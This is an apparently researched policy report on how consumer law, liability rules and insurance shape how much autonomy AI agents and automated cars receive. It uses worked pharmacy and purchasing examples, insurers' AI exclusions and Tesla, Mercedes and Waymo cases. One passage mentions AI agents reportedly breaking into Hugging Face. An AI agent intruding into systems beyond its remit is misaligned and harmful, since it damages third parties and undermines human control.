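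The United States has no general right to withdraw from online purchases. Its three-day cooling-off rule covers certain sales made away from a shop, such as those at the buyer's door. Airlines must either hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or allow free cancellation within that time, if the flight is at least a week away. A user whose agent books the wrong flight directly with an airline is therefore better protected than one whose agent buys the wrong theatre tickets.

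### Case A: the developer's terms

Her remaining option is to recover the money from the company that sold the agent. Suppose she pays $20 a month, and the terms limit the developer's liability to a year's fees. If the limit is enforceable, she can recover at most $240 of her $3,000.

| Term | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may make mistakes, so check its work | Usually helps the developer | Doesn't lower the quality the law requires unless she separately accepted a specific shortcoming |
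| The developer's liability for lost money is limited to a year's fees | Usually holds, except for fraud or deliberate wrongdoing | Void if unfair |
| The developer owes nothing for bodily injury | Usually fails in product liability | Void in product liability |
| The user must bring disputes to private arbitration, alone | Usually holds | Generally doesn't bind her |
| The user pays for a thief's transfers beyond the legal limit | Void | Void |

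American courts will ask whether the user had fair notice of the terms and whether the terms are too one-sided to enforce. Many ordinary disclaimers pass. The arbitration clause may matter more than the limit on damages, because it stops thousands of users with small losses from suing together, and few people will hire a lawyer over $3,000. Neither clause binds the FTC or a state attorney general, who can act for all the users.

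In the EU, a standard term doesn't bind consumers if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to their disadvantage. A term that made users pay for every error by the agent would be open to challenge. German law also stops companies from using standard terms to exclude liability for gross negligence. EU rules on digital services require software to work as a consumer can reasonably expect, but the remedies are repair, a lower price or an end to the contract. To recover money lost through the agent's error, a consumer has to rely on national contract law. Many national systems would require the consumer to prove that the developer was at fault, or the developer to prove that it wasn't.

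A business that uses an agent to deal with its own customers has less room to disclaim liability. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and that the correct rule appeared elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments. The award was only about C$800, but it covered a purely financial loss. Unlike the ticket buyer's agent, which was working for her, the chatbot worked for the company being sued.

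### Who has to click "confirm"

These rules give developers a weak financial reason to limit autonomy. In the earlier example, a confirmation screen costs the company $1 an order and prevents $1.50 of losses to buyers, so the company adds it only if it expects to pay at least two-thirds of those losses. Suppose the company pays nothing unless a regulator forces it to refund everyone, and it puts the chance of that at one in five. It then expects the screen to save it only 30 cents an order, less than the $1 cost, so it leaves the screen out.

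An order like Apple's would change the decision, because each further purchase without consent could bring a large penalty. The EU's authentication rule requires a similar step without any lawsuit. Both can limit an agent's autonomy by legally banning some unsupervised payments, rather than through liability.

Even these caps may leave agents considerable freedom. A user could perhaps give informed consent in advance, for example by letting an agent spend up to $200 a month at one supermarket without asking before each purchase. The budget would limit the cost of a mistake, but regulators would have to decide how specific such permission must be.

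For most larger purchases, consumer law mainly determines who must click "confirm" and who pays for mistakes afterward. Developers therefore have a reason to add a screen that records the user's approval, even if the screen omits the detail most likely to be wrong. They have a much stronger reason to show that detail if they promise to refund mistaken purchases. Competition might lead developers to make such promises, since customers who know their bank won't reimburse them may otherwise refuse to let an agent pay at all.

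## How insurers limit what agents may do

A developer that promises to refund its agent's mistaken purchases, or that owes damages to an injured patient, can pass some of the cost to an insurer. This may weaken the effect of liability on how much autonomy the developer gives the agent. If the premium is the same whether or not the agent asks before acting, and the insurer pays every claim, the developer has no financial reason to add a confirmation screen.

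Insurers can give businesses a reason to limit AI agents in three ways. They can refuse to cover agents, so that a business must bear the whole risk or do without them. They can charge more to cover an agent that acts alone than one that asks for approval. Or they can attach conditions, such as covering wrong doses only if a pharmacist approved each order, or requiring a spending limit of $500 a purchase. These restrictions may fall on the deployer rather than the developer. If a pharmacy can't insure an agent that acts alone, it may buy one that asks for approval, and the developer will then have little reason to offer more autonomy.

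### Exclusions in ordinary business policies

Most American businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which covers them if they injure someone, damage property or commit certain other wrongs, such as defamation. Older policies generally didn't mention AI, so they probably cover injuries it causes. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording for American insurers. In January 2026 it made three optional exclusions available.

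| Form | Cover it removes for harm "arising out of" generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and invasion of privacy |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate insurance for products and completed work |

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as a learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". The language models inside today's agents fit that definition, but a policyholder might still argue that an agent's order for pills is an action rather than content. Verisk confirmed in July that it was working on exclusions specifically for AI agents, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington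 think tank CSIS.

The broadest form removes cover where tort exposure is greatest. A pharmacy whose agent causes the injury in Case B could lose its insurance for the patient's claim. The form matters much less in Case A, because general liability insurance mostly doesn't cover purely financial losses anyway. In Case C, the victim may also have trouble claiming on its own insurance. Many cyber policies cover attacks by a human intruder or a human's malicious code, and according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, the break-in at Hugging Face may not clearly meet either definition.

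None of the three forms distinguishes between levels of autonomy, so an agent that only drafts counts as "generative AI" just as much as one that acts alone. Adding a human approver probably wouldn't restore the pharmacy's cover either, since Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that the exclusion may apply even when AI is only one of several causes. The forms therefore give a business a reason to avoid AI, or to use it more carefully because the business will pay for any harm itself, but they offer no discount for choosing an agent that asks for approval before acting.

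Some insurers use even broader wording. W.R. Berkley's exclusion covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an insurer might refuse a claim merely because the plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes another exclusion that applies to claims "in any way involving" generative AI.

Nobody seems to know how many policies contain these exclusions. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a count of 4,078 state filing records up to 31 July, 2,369 of them in force. The count covers regulatory filings rather than policies, and one insurer can file in many states. The company that made the count also sells insurance. *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed, but not all of them have applied the exclusions.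 AIG, for example, filed for one but said it had no plans to use it. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, said he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

### The brokers' objection

Brokers, who buy insurance on behalf of businesses, dislike the broad exclusions. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October that the exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty". His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI will be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. Suppose an agent proposes the wrong dose, a tired pharmacist approves it and the patient doesn't read the label. The insurer can blame the AI, while the pharmacy can point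 out that general liability insurance has always covered careless staff.

Lam defends the forms by arguing that they let an insurer exclude AI and keep covering everything else a business does, when it might otherwise refuse the customer altogether. That seems right for a builder who uses AI for a few estimates, but the remaining coverage helps much less if AI agents do most of a company's work.

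The retreat may also turn out smaller than the filings suggest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by insurers, brokers and AI researchers, describes insurers' exposure to agents as largely unpriced. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that more than 90% of this exposure may sit in conventional policies that neither include nor exclude AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which led the study, sells insurance for agents, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey also expect worries about insurability to prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a market for dedicated AI coverage is developing.

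Even a policy without an AI exclusion may not cover harm from a deliberate decision about an agent's autonomy. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against claims that it had negligently designed its platforms to be addictive. General liability policies cover accidents, and insurers could similarly argue that a company acts deliberately when it removes an agent's confirmation screen to increase sales.

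### Policies written for AI

Several insurers now sell the cover that the exclusions remove.

| Seller | What it covers | What the customer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | An AI system that performs worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate | Agree on a measurable target with the insurer |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output and regulatory violations, up to $25m per customer | Not specified in public summaries |
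| Testudo | Injury, property damage, financial loss, defamation and data leaks from AI that a business bought from someone else | No lengthy audit |
| AIUC | AI agents, up to $50m per customer | Pass certification under AIUC-1, with outside tests every quarter |

AIUC comes closest to making insurance depend on an agent's behaviour. Its founders include an early Anthropic employee and a former executive of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to Fortune (2025). They wrote the AIUC-1 standard and sell insurance based on it. A lax standard would attract customers but could leave AIUC paying more claims later. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

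Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every agent that a customer runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that can stop an agent from making a payment controls how much the agent can do on its own, even if the developer designed it to act alone.

Most of these products serve deployers rather than the companies that build agents. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the American insurance agents' association Big I, reports that Testudo won't yet insure developers, or vendors that adapt someone else's model. Smaller deployers are getting more choice. In November the insurer Cowbell announced a policy for American businesses whose agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone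 AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

Insurers usually quote such policies customer by customer, so outsiders rarely see the price. The Geneva Association, the industry's research body, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative AI cover. This indicates demand for the cover, but not whether an agent that acts alone costs more to insure than one that asks first.

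### From claims to a premium

An invented example shows why insurance might cost more for a more autonomous agent, and why an insurer might refuse to quote a price. An insurer covers 1,000 pharmacies that use the health agent described earlier, and each pharmacy handles 5,000 of the agent's orders a year. If one order in 10,000 has a wrong dose and each resulting injury costs $40,000, each pharmacy can expect one claim every two years, or an average of $20,000 a year. The insurer adds $10,000 for expenses and profit and charges each pharmacy $30,000 a year.

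If the errors are unrelated, the insurer can easily cover the claims. It expects 500 a year, costing $20m, and even a very bad year would bring only about 570, costing $23m. The screen that compares the old and new doses prevents 60% of the injuries. Adding it cuts a pharmacy's expected claims to $8,000 a year and its premium to $18,000, so the pharmacy saves $12,000 a year by using the less autonomous version.

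The insurer can offer that discount only if it knows who uses the screen. If half the pharmacies use it and the insurer can't tell which, it has to charge all of them $24,000. Those that use the screen overpay by $6,000, so some of them cancel. The remaining customers are riskier on average, and the price rises towards $30,000. Pharmacies then save nothing on insurance by keeping the screen on.

Errors may also happen at many pharmacies at once, because every pharmacy runs the same model. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update causes 20 wrong doses at every pharmacy before anyone notices. That would cost $800m. The average yearly loss adds only $8,000 to each pharmacy's premium, but the insurer needs $800m available in case it happens. If investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, each pharmacy has to pay another $64,000.

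| Yearly cost per pharmacy | Agent acts alone | Agent shows the dose first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| Expenses and profit | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Average cost of a faulty update | $8,000 | $3,200 |
| Return on money held for a faulty update | $64,000 | $25,600 |
| **Premium** | **$102,000** | **$46,800** |

The autonomous agent now costs $102,000 to insure, although its claims average $28,000. Many pharmacies would refuse to pay that much. The screen now saves $55,200, up from $12,000, if people catch as many errors during a faulty update as they normally do. Correlated failure can therefore make premiums depend much more on autonomy.

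The insurer could spread its business across pharmacies that use different models. With four models, each with the same 1% risk and unrelated faults, one bad update would cost about $200m, and the premium for the autonomous agent would fall to around $54,000. But only a handful of companies make leading models, and thousands of businesses use software built on them. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has warned that insurers couldn't afford a mistake by one AI provider that produced 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Other kinds of AI carry the same danger. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a faulty vision system that approves an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of claims instead of one bad unit.

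The insurer may not know whether the chance of a bad update is 1% or 5%. Its average cost per pharmacy would be $8,000 at 1% and $40,000 at 5%. Past claims offer little guidance, since the AI losses CSIS lists range from Air Canada's C$812 to Anthropic's $1.5bn copyright settlement. An insurer this uncertain may refuse cover or set a low limit. If it paid each pharmacy no more than $100,000 a year, a bad update would cost it at most $100m, but each pharmacy would have to pay the other $700,000 itself.

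### What OpenAI and Anthropic can buy

The largest AI developers can buy little insurance compared with what they might owe. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300m for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times that amount, and CSIS describes Anthropic as paying it from its own funds. The OpenAI figure is more than a year old, so the company's cover may have changed.

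Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks. A captive helps a company save for claims and can buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Without reinsurance, a captive only moves money within the same group, so the company still pays for the harm it causes and has a financial reason to be careful. But no outside insurer examines the product and decides whether to cover it.

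An outside insurer would have little power over these companies. If it required an approval step that cost OpenAI $1bn in sales, OpenAI would be better off dropping a policy that pays at most $300m.

Insurers have more influence over the businesses that use these models. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months. Under those terms, a pharmacy chain that pays $200,000 a year and faces $3m in claims from injured patients could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI, and its own general liability insurance might exclude claims involving AI. The patients might still be able to sue OpenAI directly, but the chain has a good reason to choose an agent that asks before acting, or to pay for specialist insurance.

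### Insurers as private regulators

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can do much of the work of safety regulators, sometimes better than governments. Insurers pay for accidents, so they have reason to find out what causes them, charge careful customers less and turn reckless ones away. Some historical examples support this argument. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and American states and cities have written its safety codes into law. Car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have influenced car design.

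*The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), by Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, argues that insurers often do little to reduce risk. Finding out which precautions work is expensive, and rivals can copy the results for free. An insurer that demands an unpopular precaution may lose the customer to one that doesn't. Insurers can also profit from a dangerous activity without making it safer, as long as the premium is high enough.

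Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and its record mostly supports the sceptics. In a 2025 study summarised by CSIS, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover rather than on security. The insurers set shallow requirements, enforced them inconsistently, and arguably helped to finance criminals by reimbursing ransom payments. AI insurers already face similar competition, as Testudo's promise to avoid lengthy audits suggests. A customer that finds AIUC's quarterly tests too burdensome can look for an insurer that requires less.

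CSIS accepts this account but says the failure happened because cyber insurers could not see how customers managed their security. It recommends licensed organisations that would check AI systems against agreed standards. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed that idea, sponsored the paper. Connecticut will try the idea from July 2027, licensing up to five such organisations in a voluntary pilot. A company that passes will be able to use the result as evidence in a lawsuit, which gives it a reason to take part even if its premium stays the same.

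Insurers can't simply reuse their cyber checklists. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, reviewed 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found that standard cyber controls would not have helped in 329 of them. A password check can establish who is using an agent, but not whether the agent's decision is sensible or within its authority.

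Limits on autonomy address that problem more directly, and some are probably easier to verify than ordinary security. An insurer can check a spending limit in the agent's settings, but it can't easily tell whether a customer's staff will click on a fraudulent email. Settings may change after the insurer checks them, however, since users of some agents can turn off approval requirements themselves. An insurer that bases premiums on an agent's autonomy therefore needs regular access to logs, which some customers will refuse to give.

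### Compulsory insurance

Businesses can reject an insurer's conditions more easily when insurance is optional. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. He expects insurers to investigate the companies and push them to spend more on safety. Compulsory cover would also ensure some money for victims of companies that could not pay damages themselves.

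Under the American nuclear scheme, which dates from 1957, each operator buys private insurance, all operators contribute to a second layer after a large accident, and the federal government backs both. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* outlines an AI version with about $500m of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. The fund would give developers a reason to care about each other's safety, since each would help pay for a rival's disaster. But government support above it could encourage risk-taking if companies expected taxpayers to cover the largest losses.

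Such a scheme would also be harder to run for AI than for nuclear power. The United States has roughly 100 commercial reactors, all in known places under one regulator. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses, and courts would have to decide whether the losses all came from one event.

The amount of compulsory cover would matter to small developers. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for high-risk AI systems, with liability capped at €2m for death or injury, but the Commission left the requirement out of its 2022 proposal. Specialist insurers could probably provide €2m of cover today. A $500m minimum would be ten times AIUC's maximum, so a small developer probably couldn't buy it at any price. The requirement would then effectively ban small developers, while the largest companies might qualify by proving they could pay claims themselves.

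Even affordable insurance could favour large companies. Suppose $50m of cover costs $500,000 a year. That is a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that earns $2m, but a trivial expense for a company that earns $10bn. A start-up with few users should pay less because it will cause fewer accidents. But an insurer may have to do almost as much work to examine the start-up's agent as one with a million users.

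It may be justified to exclude some judgment-proof developers, who couldn't pay for all the harm their agents might cause, but Shavell warns that financial requirements can also exclude developers whose agents would be worth having anyway. A law could reduce this problem by requiring cover in proportion to the harm an agent could do. An agent that drafts emails might need no cover, one that books travel might need $1m, and one that orders medicine without approval might need $50m. A start-up that couldn't afford $50m of cover could still sell a version that asks for approval first.

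## Automated driving: where responsibility passes from driver to maker

Cars are the best-documented test of whether liability limits autonomy. Engineers have agreed on levels of driving automation, companies sell or operate vehicles at several of those levels, and compulsory insurance produces records of what crashes cost. The injuries are physical, so tort law covers them much as it covers injuries from the wrong dose of medicine in Case B.

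### The step from Level 2 to Level 3

SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from Level 0, where a person does everything, to Level 5, where a car could drive anywhere without help. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an institute funded by American car insurers, describes the levels that matter here. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must always stay alert and ready to take over. At Level 3, the car drives itself in specified conditions while someone sits ready to take over if prompted. At Level 4, the car needs no human supervision under certain conditions.

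A car's level on SAE's scale doesn't determine liability, but it affects what counts as carelessness by the driver. At Level 2, the driver's job is to watch the road, so if the system should have prevented a crash, she usually should have too. The maker may share the blame, but it can nearly always blame her as well. At Level 3, the maker has told her that she may watch a film, so watching one isn't careless, and the car's driving becomes the obvious thing to blame.

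The driver still has to take over when the car alerts her. Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, allows her ten seconds, during which a car travelling at 40 mph covers about 590 feet. A lawsuit over a Level 3 crash may therefore depend on whether the alert came early enough.

| System | Level | What the person must do | Who probably answers for a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 2 | Watch the road throughout | Mostly the driver, with Tesla liable for a share if its design was defective |
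| Mercedes Drive Pilot | 3 | Take over when asked | Mercedes while the system drives, the driver if she ignores a request |
| Tesla's taxis with no employee on board | 4 | Nothing | Tesla |
| Waymo's taxis | 4 | Nothing | Waymo |

### Why Mercedes paused Drive Pilot

Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and in the United States in 2023. It worked in highway traffic jams at up to 40 mph and let the driver look at a game or a film, according to Slashdot's *Mercedes Temporarily Scraps Its Level 3 'Eyes-off' Driving Feature*. It also needed daylight, good weather and clear lane markings. WardsAuto reports that American customers could use it only in California and Nevada, and InsideEVs puts the price at $2,500 a year.

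At the launch, Mercedes said it would take responsibility for crashes that Drive Pilot caused if the driver had used it properly and taken over when asked. A public statement like this is not a contract with everyone on the road, so an injured stranger would still have to bring an ordinary claim. But Mercedes had advertised that drivers could look away, so it would have been awkward for the company to blame a driver for doing so.

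Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class it presented in January 2026. WardsAuto reports that the company had reassessed American regulation and the system's value to customers. At Level 3, legal responsibility for driving shifts to the car under certain conditions, and WardsAuto calls certifying such a system state by state a complex challenge. Slashdot cites middling demand and high costs, and TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* adds limited usability and supplier changes. Legal responsibility may have played a part in the decision, but WardsAuto describes certification as the obstacle, not the cost of claims.

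A rough calculation suggests that ordinary claims were not the problem. Suppose a driver causes an average of $800 a year in claims, and Drive Pilot does a tenth of her driving as safely as she would. Mercedes would then take on about $80 a year in expected claims, while the subscription brings in $2,500 a year. A rare, very large verdict could matter more. With 10,000 subscribers, Mercedes would collect $25m a year, and a single $243m verdict, the size of one against Tesla in 2025, would equal almost ten years of that revenue.

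The replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, does more of the driving but gives the driver less freedom. It works on city streets, and Mercedes plans to offer it across the United States, but InsideEVs says the driver must keep hands on the wheel and eyes on the road. Mercedes calls it "Level 2++", which isn't a level on SAE's scale. The company is also preparing to go beyond Level 3. Soares's *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* describes a version of the new S-Class for Level 4 taxis, which passengers will book through Uber.

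### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, switched on. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it, and the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* recounts. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

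Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation. She let others proceed and allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, Fortune reported. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three more features, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) lists:

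- software to stop drivers using Autopilot on roads such as this one
- cameras to check that the driver was watching
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

The first two would have restricted when the car could help with the driving, while the third would have made the car more capable. A design claim can therefore push a maker towards more automation or less.

In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129m, of which Tesla owed roughly $43m, and added $200m in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had settled separately. Fortune reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60m, about a quarter of what the jury ordered it to pay.

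Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce the total to about $170m. A Florida bill to restrict makers' liability for driver-assistance systems died in committee in March, but its sponsor could file it again.

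Tesla has since settled other suits before a jury could decide them. One was over a fatal 2023 crash involving Full Self-Driving (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026). Another was over a car that hit a parked fire truck (Lambert, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, 2026).

The Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups predict that the *Benavides* verdict will make companies abandon new safety features. They argue that the jury punished Tesla for leaving out more technology only because the company had already included some, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They also warn that braking for obstacles outside the lane could make a car stop for imaginary threats and be hit from behind. That is a fair objection to that kind of braking, but it doesn't apply to restricting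 where Autopilot works or to monitoring the driver. The groups represent companies with an interest in lower damages, and their brief gives no example of a maker that dropped a feature because of the verdict.

Tesla's later decisions mostly run against the Chamber's prediction of a retreat. It did stop fitting Autopilot's steering function as standard in North America in January 2026, but buyers could still subscribe to Full Self-Driving, which does much more. In the same month, five months after the verdict, Tesla began running some taxis in Austin with no employee inside. The $243m judgment is about a quarter of 1% of Tesla's 2025 revenue, so a single verdict of that size may be too small to change its plans.

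### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the people inside. Blaming the human operator instead protects the technology and its maker, at the operator's expense.

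In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been streaming a television show on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez was partly to blame, but her job was to stay alert for hours while the car drove itself. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warns that the monotony of supervising such a system makes people less attentive, and that many drivers trust it too much.

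McGee fits Elish's concept less well, because he had a foot on the accelerator and could have stopped the car, and because the jury did not place all the blame on him. The concept probably applies best to Level 2 crashes that never reach a jury, where the driver's insurer pays and nobody examines the software.

### Waymo, which has no driver to blame

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, carries passengers in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. It operates the fleet itself, so after a crash it can blame another motorist but not a driver of its own car. Until July 2026, California police had nobody to ticket when one of these cars broke a traffic law, but they can now send the company a notice.

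Insurance claims are the most useful measure of Waymo's exposure because they count the times someone sought money from it. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with a benchmark for human drivers. The benchmark came from more than 500,000 liability claims over more than 200 billion miles, adjusted for the postal areas where Waymo operates.

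| Type of claim | Claims against Waymo | Expected for human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | Reduction compared with drivers of recent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 90% |

Both differences are statistically significant, as *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes. But the injury figure rests on only two claims, both still open at the time of the study. Two more claims would have reduced the injury difference to 85%. Waymo employees co-wrote the study.

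The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety provides a more independent check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of their automated cars' crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This was meant to exclude minor events, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. They found 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance in the same places. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

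*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports Waymo's own later estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles. That is more than ten times the distance covered by the Swiss Re comparison.

These results don't show that driverless cars in general are safe. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that such comparisons need mileage figures, so they can cover only operators that publish them. IIHS found that Waymo published its figures voluntarily but other companies didn't, so nobody can make the same comparison for Tesla's driverless taxis.

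Insurers disagree about whether they know enough to price automated driving. In January 2026, the insurer Lemonade said it would roughly halve its per-mile price for Teslas while Full Self-Driving was on, which rewards customers for using more automation. But NAMIC, a trade association of insurers, wants credible data on the frequency, cost and causes of losses before its members charge different rates for automated miles (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

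### Deciding who pays before the crash

Britain and Germany have written rules for automated cars so that courts don't have to settle responsibility after each crash. Their rules differ, but neither country makes the manufacturer pay for every crash.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an "authorised self-driving entity" for every car the government approves as self-driving. This will usually be the maker or the software developer. It must keep the car driving safely and legally, and have enough money to meet its obligations. If it doesn't, regulators can fine it or withdraw the car's authorisation. The car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

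The person in the driving seat, whom the act calls the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. If the car runs a red light, she has committed no offence. She must still arrange insurance and make sure everyone wears a seat belt, and she loses the immunity if she ignores a proper request to take over. The act also makes it an offence to market a driver-assistance system in a way that might convince people it can drive itself. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

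The immunity concerns criminal law. Compensation falls under an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the insurer pay first when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, which may be the maker. The victim doesn't have to prove anything about the software, but the maker pays only if the insurer pursues a claim against it. An insurer is unlikely to hire software experts to recover £4,000 paid for a damaged bumper.

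In Germany, the car's keeper, usually its owner, is strictly liable for injuries and damage the car causes, whether or not a person was driving, and must carry insurance. In 2017 Germany changed its road traffic law to let drivers of Level 3 cars turn their attention away from the road if they stay ready to take over. The same reform doubled the cap on the keeper's strict liability for automated cars to €10m for deaths and injuries. It also requires the car to record when control passes between the person and the system, so a court can tell which was driving. A 2021 law extended the rules to Level 4 cars and requires a "technical supervisor" who can switch the system off remotely. As in Britain, the insurer decides whether to pursue the maker.

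*Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) describes Waymo's arrangement in Germany, which covers motor fleet, general liability and product liability insurance. If Waymo keeps the cars as well as developing the system that drives them, it will pay for both the motor and the product liability insurance, so a dispute over which one covers a crash should matter much less to it.

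Mercedes first sold Drive Pilot in Germany, which is weak evidence that clear rules can encourage a maker to accept responsibility. Mercedes is a German company and would probably have started there anyway.

### Does liability keep a human in charge?

Mercedes accepted responsibility for Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, at launch, and later blamed regulation, cost and weak demand for its return to Level 2. Liability therefore may not be what stops makers at Level 2, even though Level 3 cars are rare. Drive Pilot's price was $2,500 a year, and it let drivers look away only in slow traffic, in daylight, in two states. That is poor value for most people, whoever pays for the crashes. Those narrow conditions might reflect fear of liability, but safety rules and technical limits could equally explain them. For example, international rules originally restricted Level 3 systems to 60 km/h (about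 37 mph).

Liability may raise the cost of going beyond Level 2, but Waymo's expansion shows that it hasn't prevented it. The company plans to increase its fleet fivefold to 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, using $5bn it raised in October, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). It is expanding even though its cars have no driver to share the blame.

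Liability may instead favour systems that keep a human nominally in charge. Suppose people supervising Level 2 cars cause 100 injury claims, as ordinary drivers would over the same distance, and a driverless fleet causes eight, as the Swiss Re comparison suggests. The fleet's operator pays all eight. If the Level 2 maker had to pay a third of every claim, as Tesla did in *Benavides*, it would bear the equivalent of 33 claims and would have good reason to prefer the driverless system. But suits over Tesla's crashes often end in dismissal or settlement, and most crashes probably never lead to a claim against the maker. If the maker pays a third of only three claims in 100, it bears the equivalent of one, and the driverless system costs its maker eight times as much despite being much safer.

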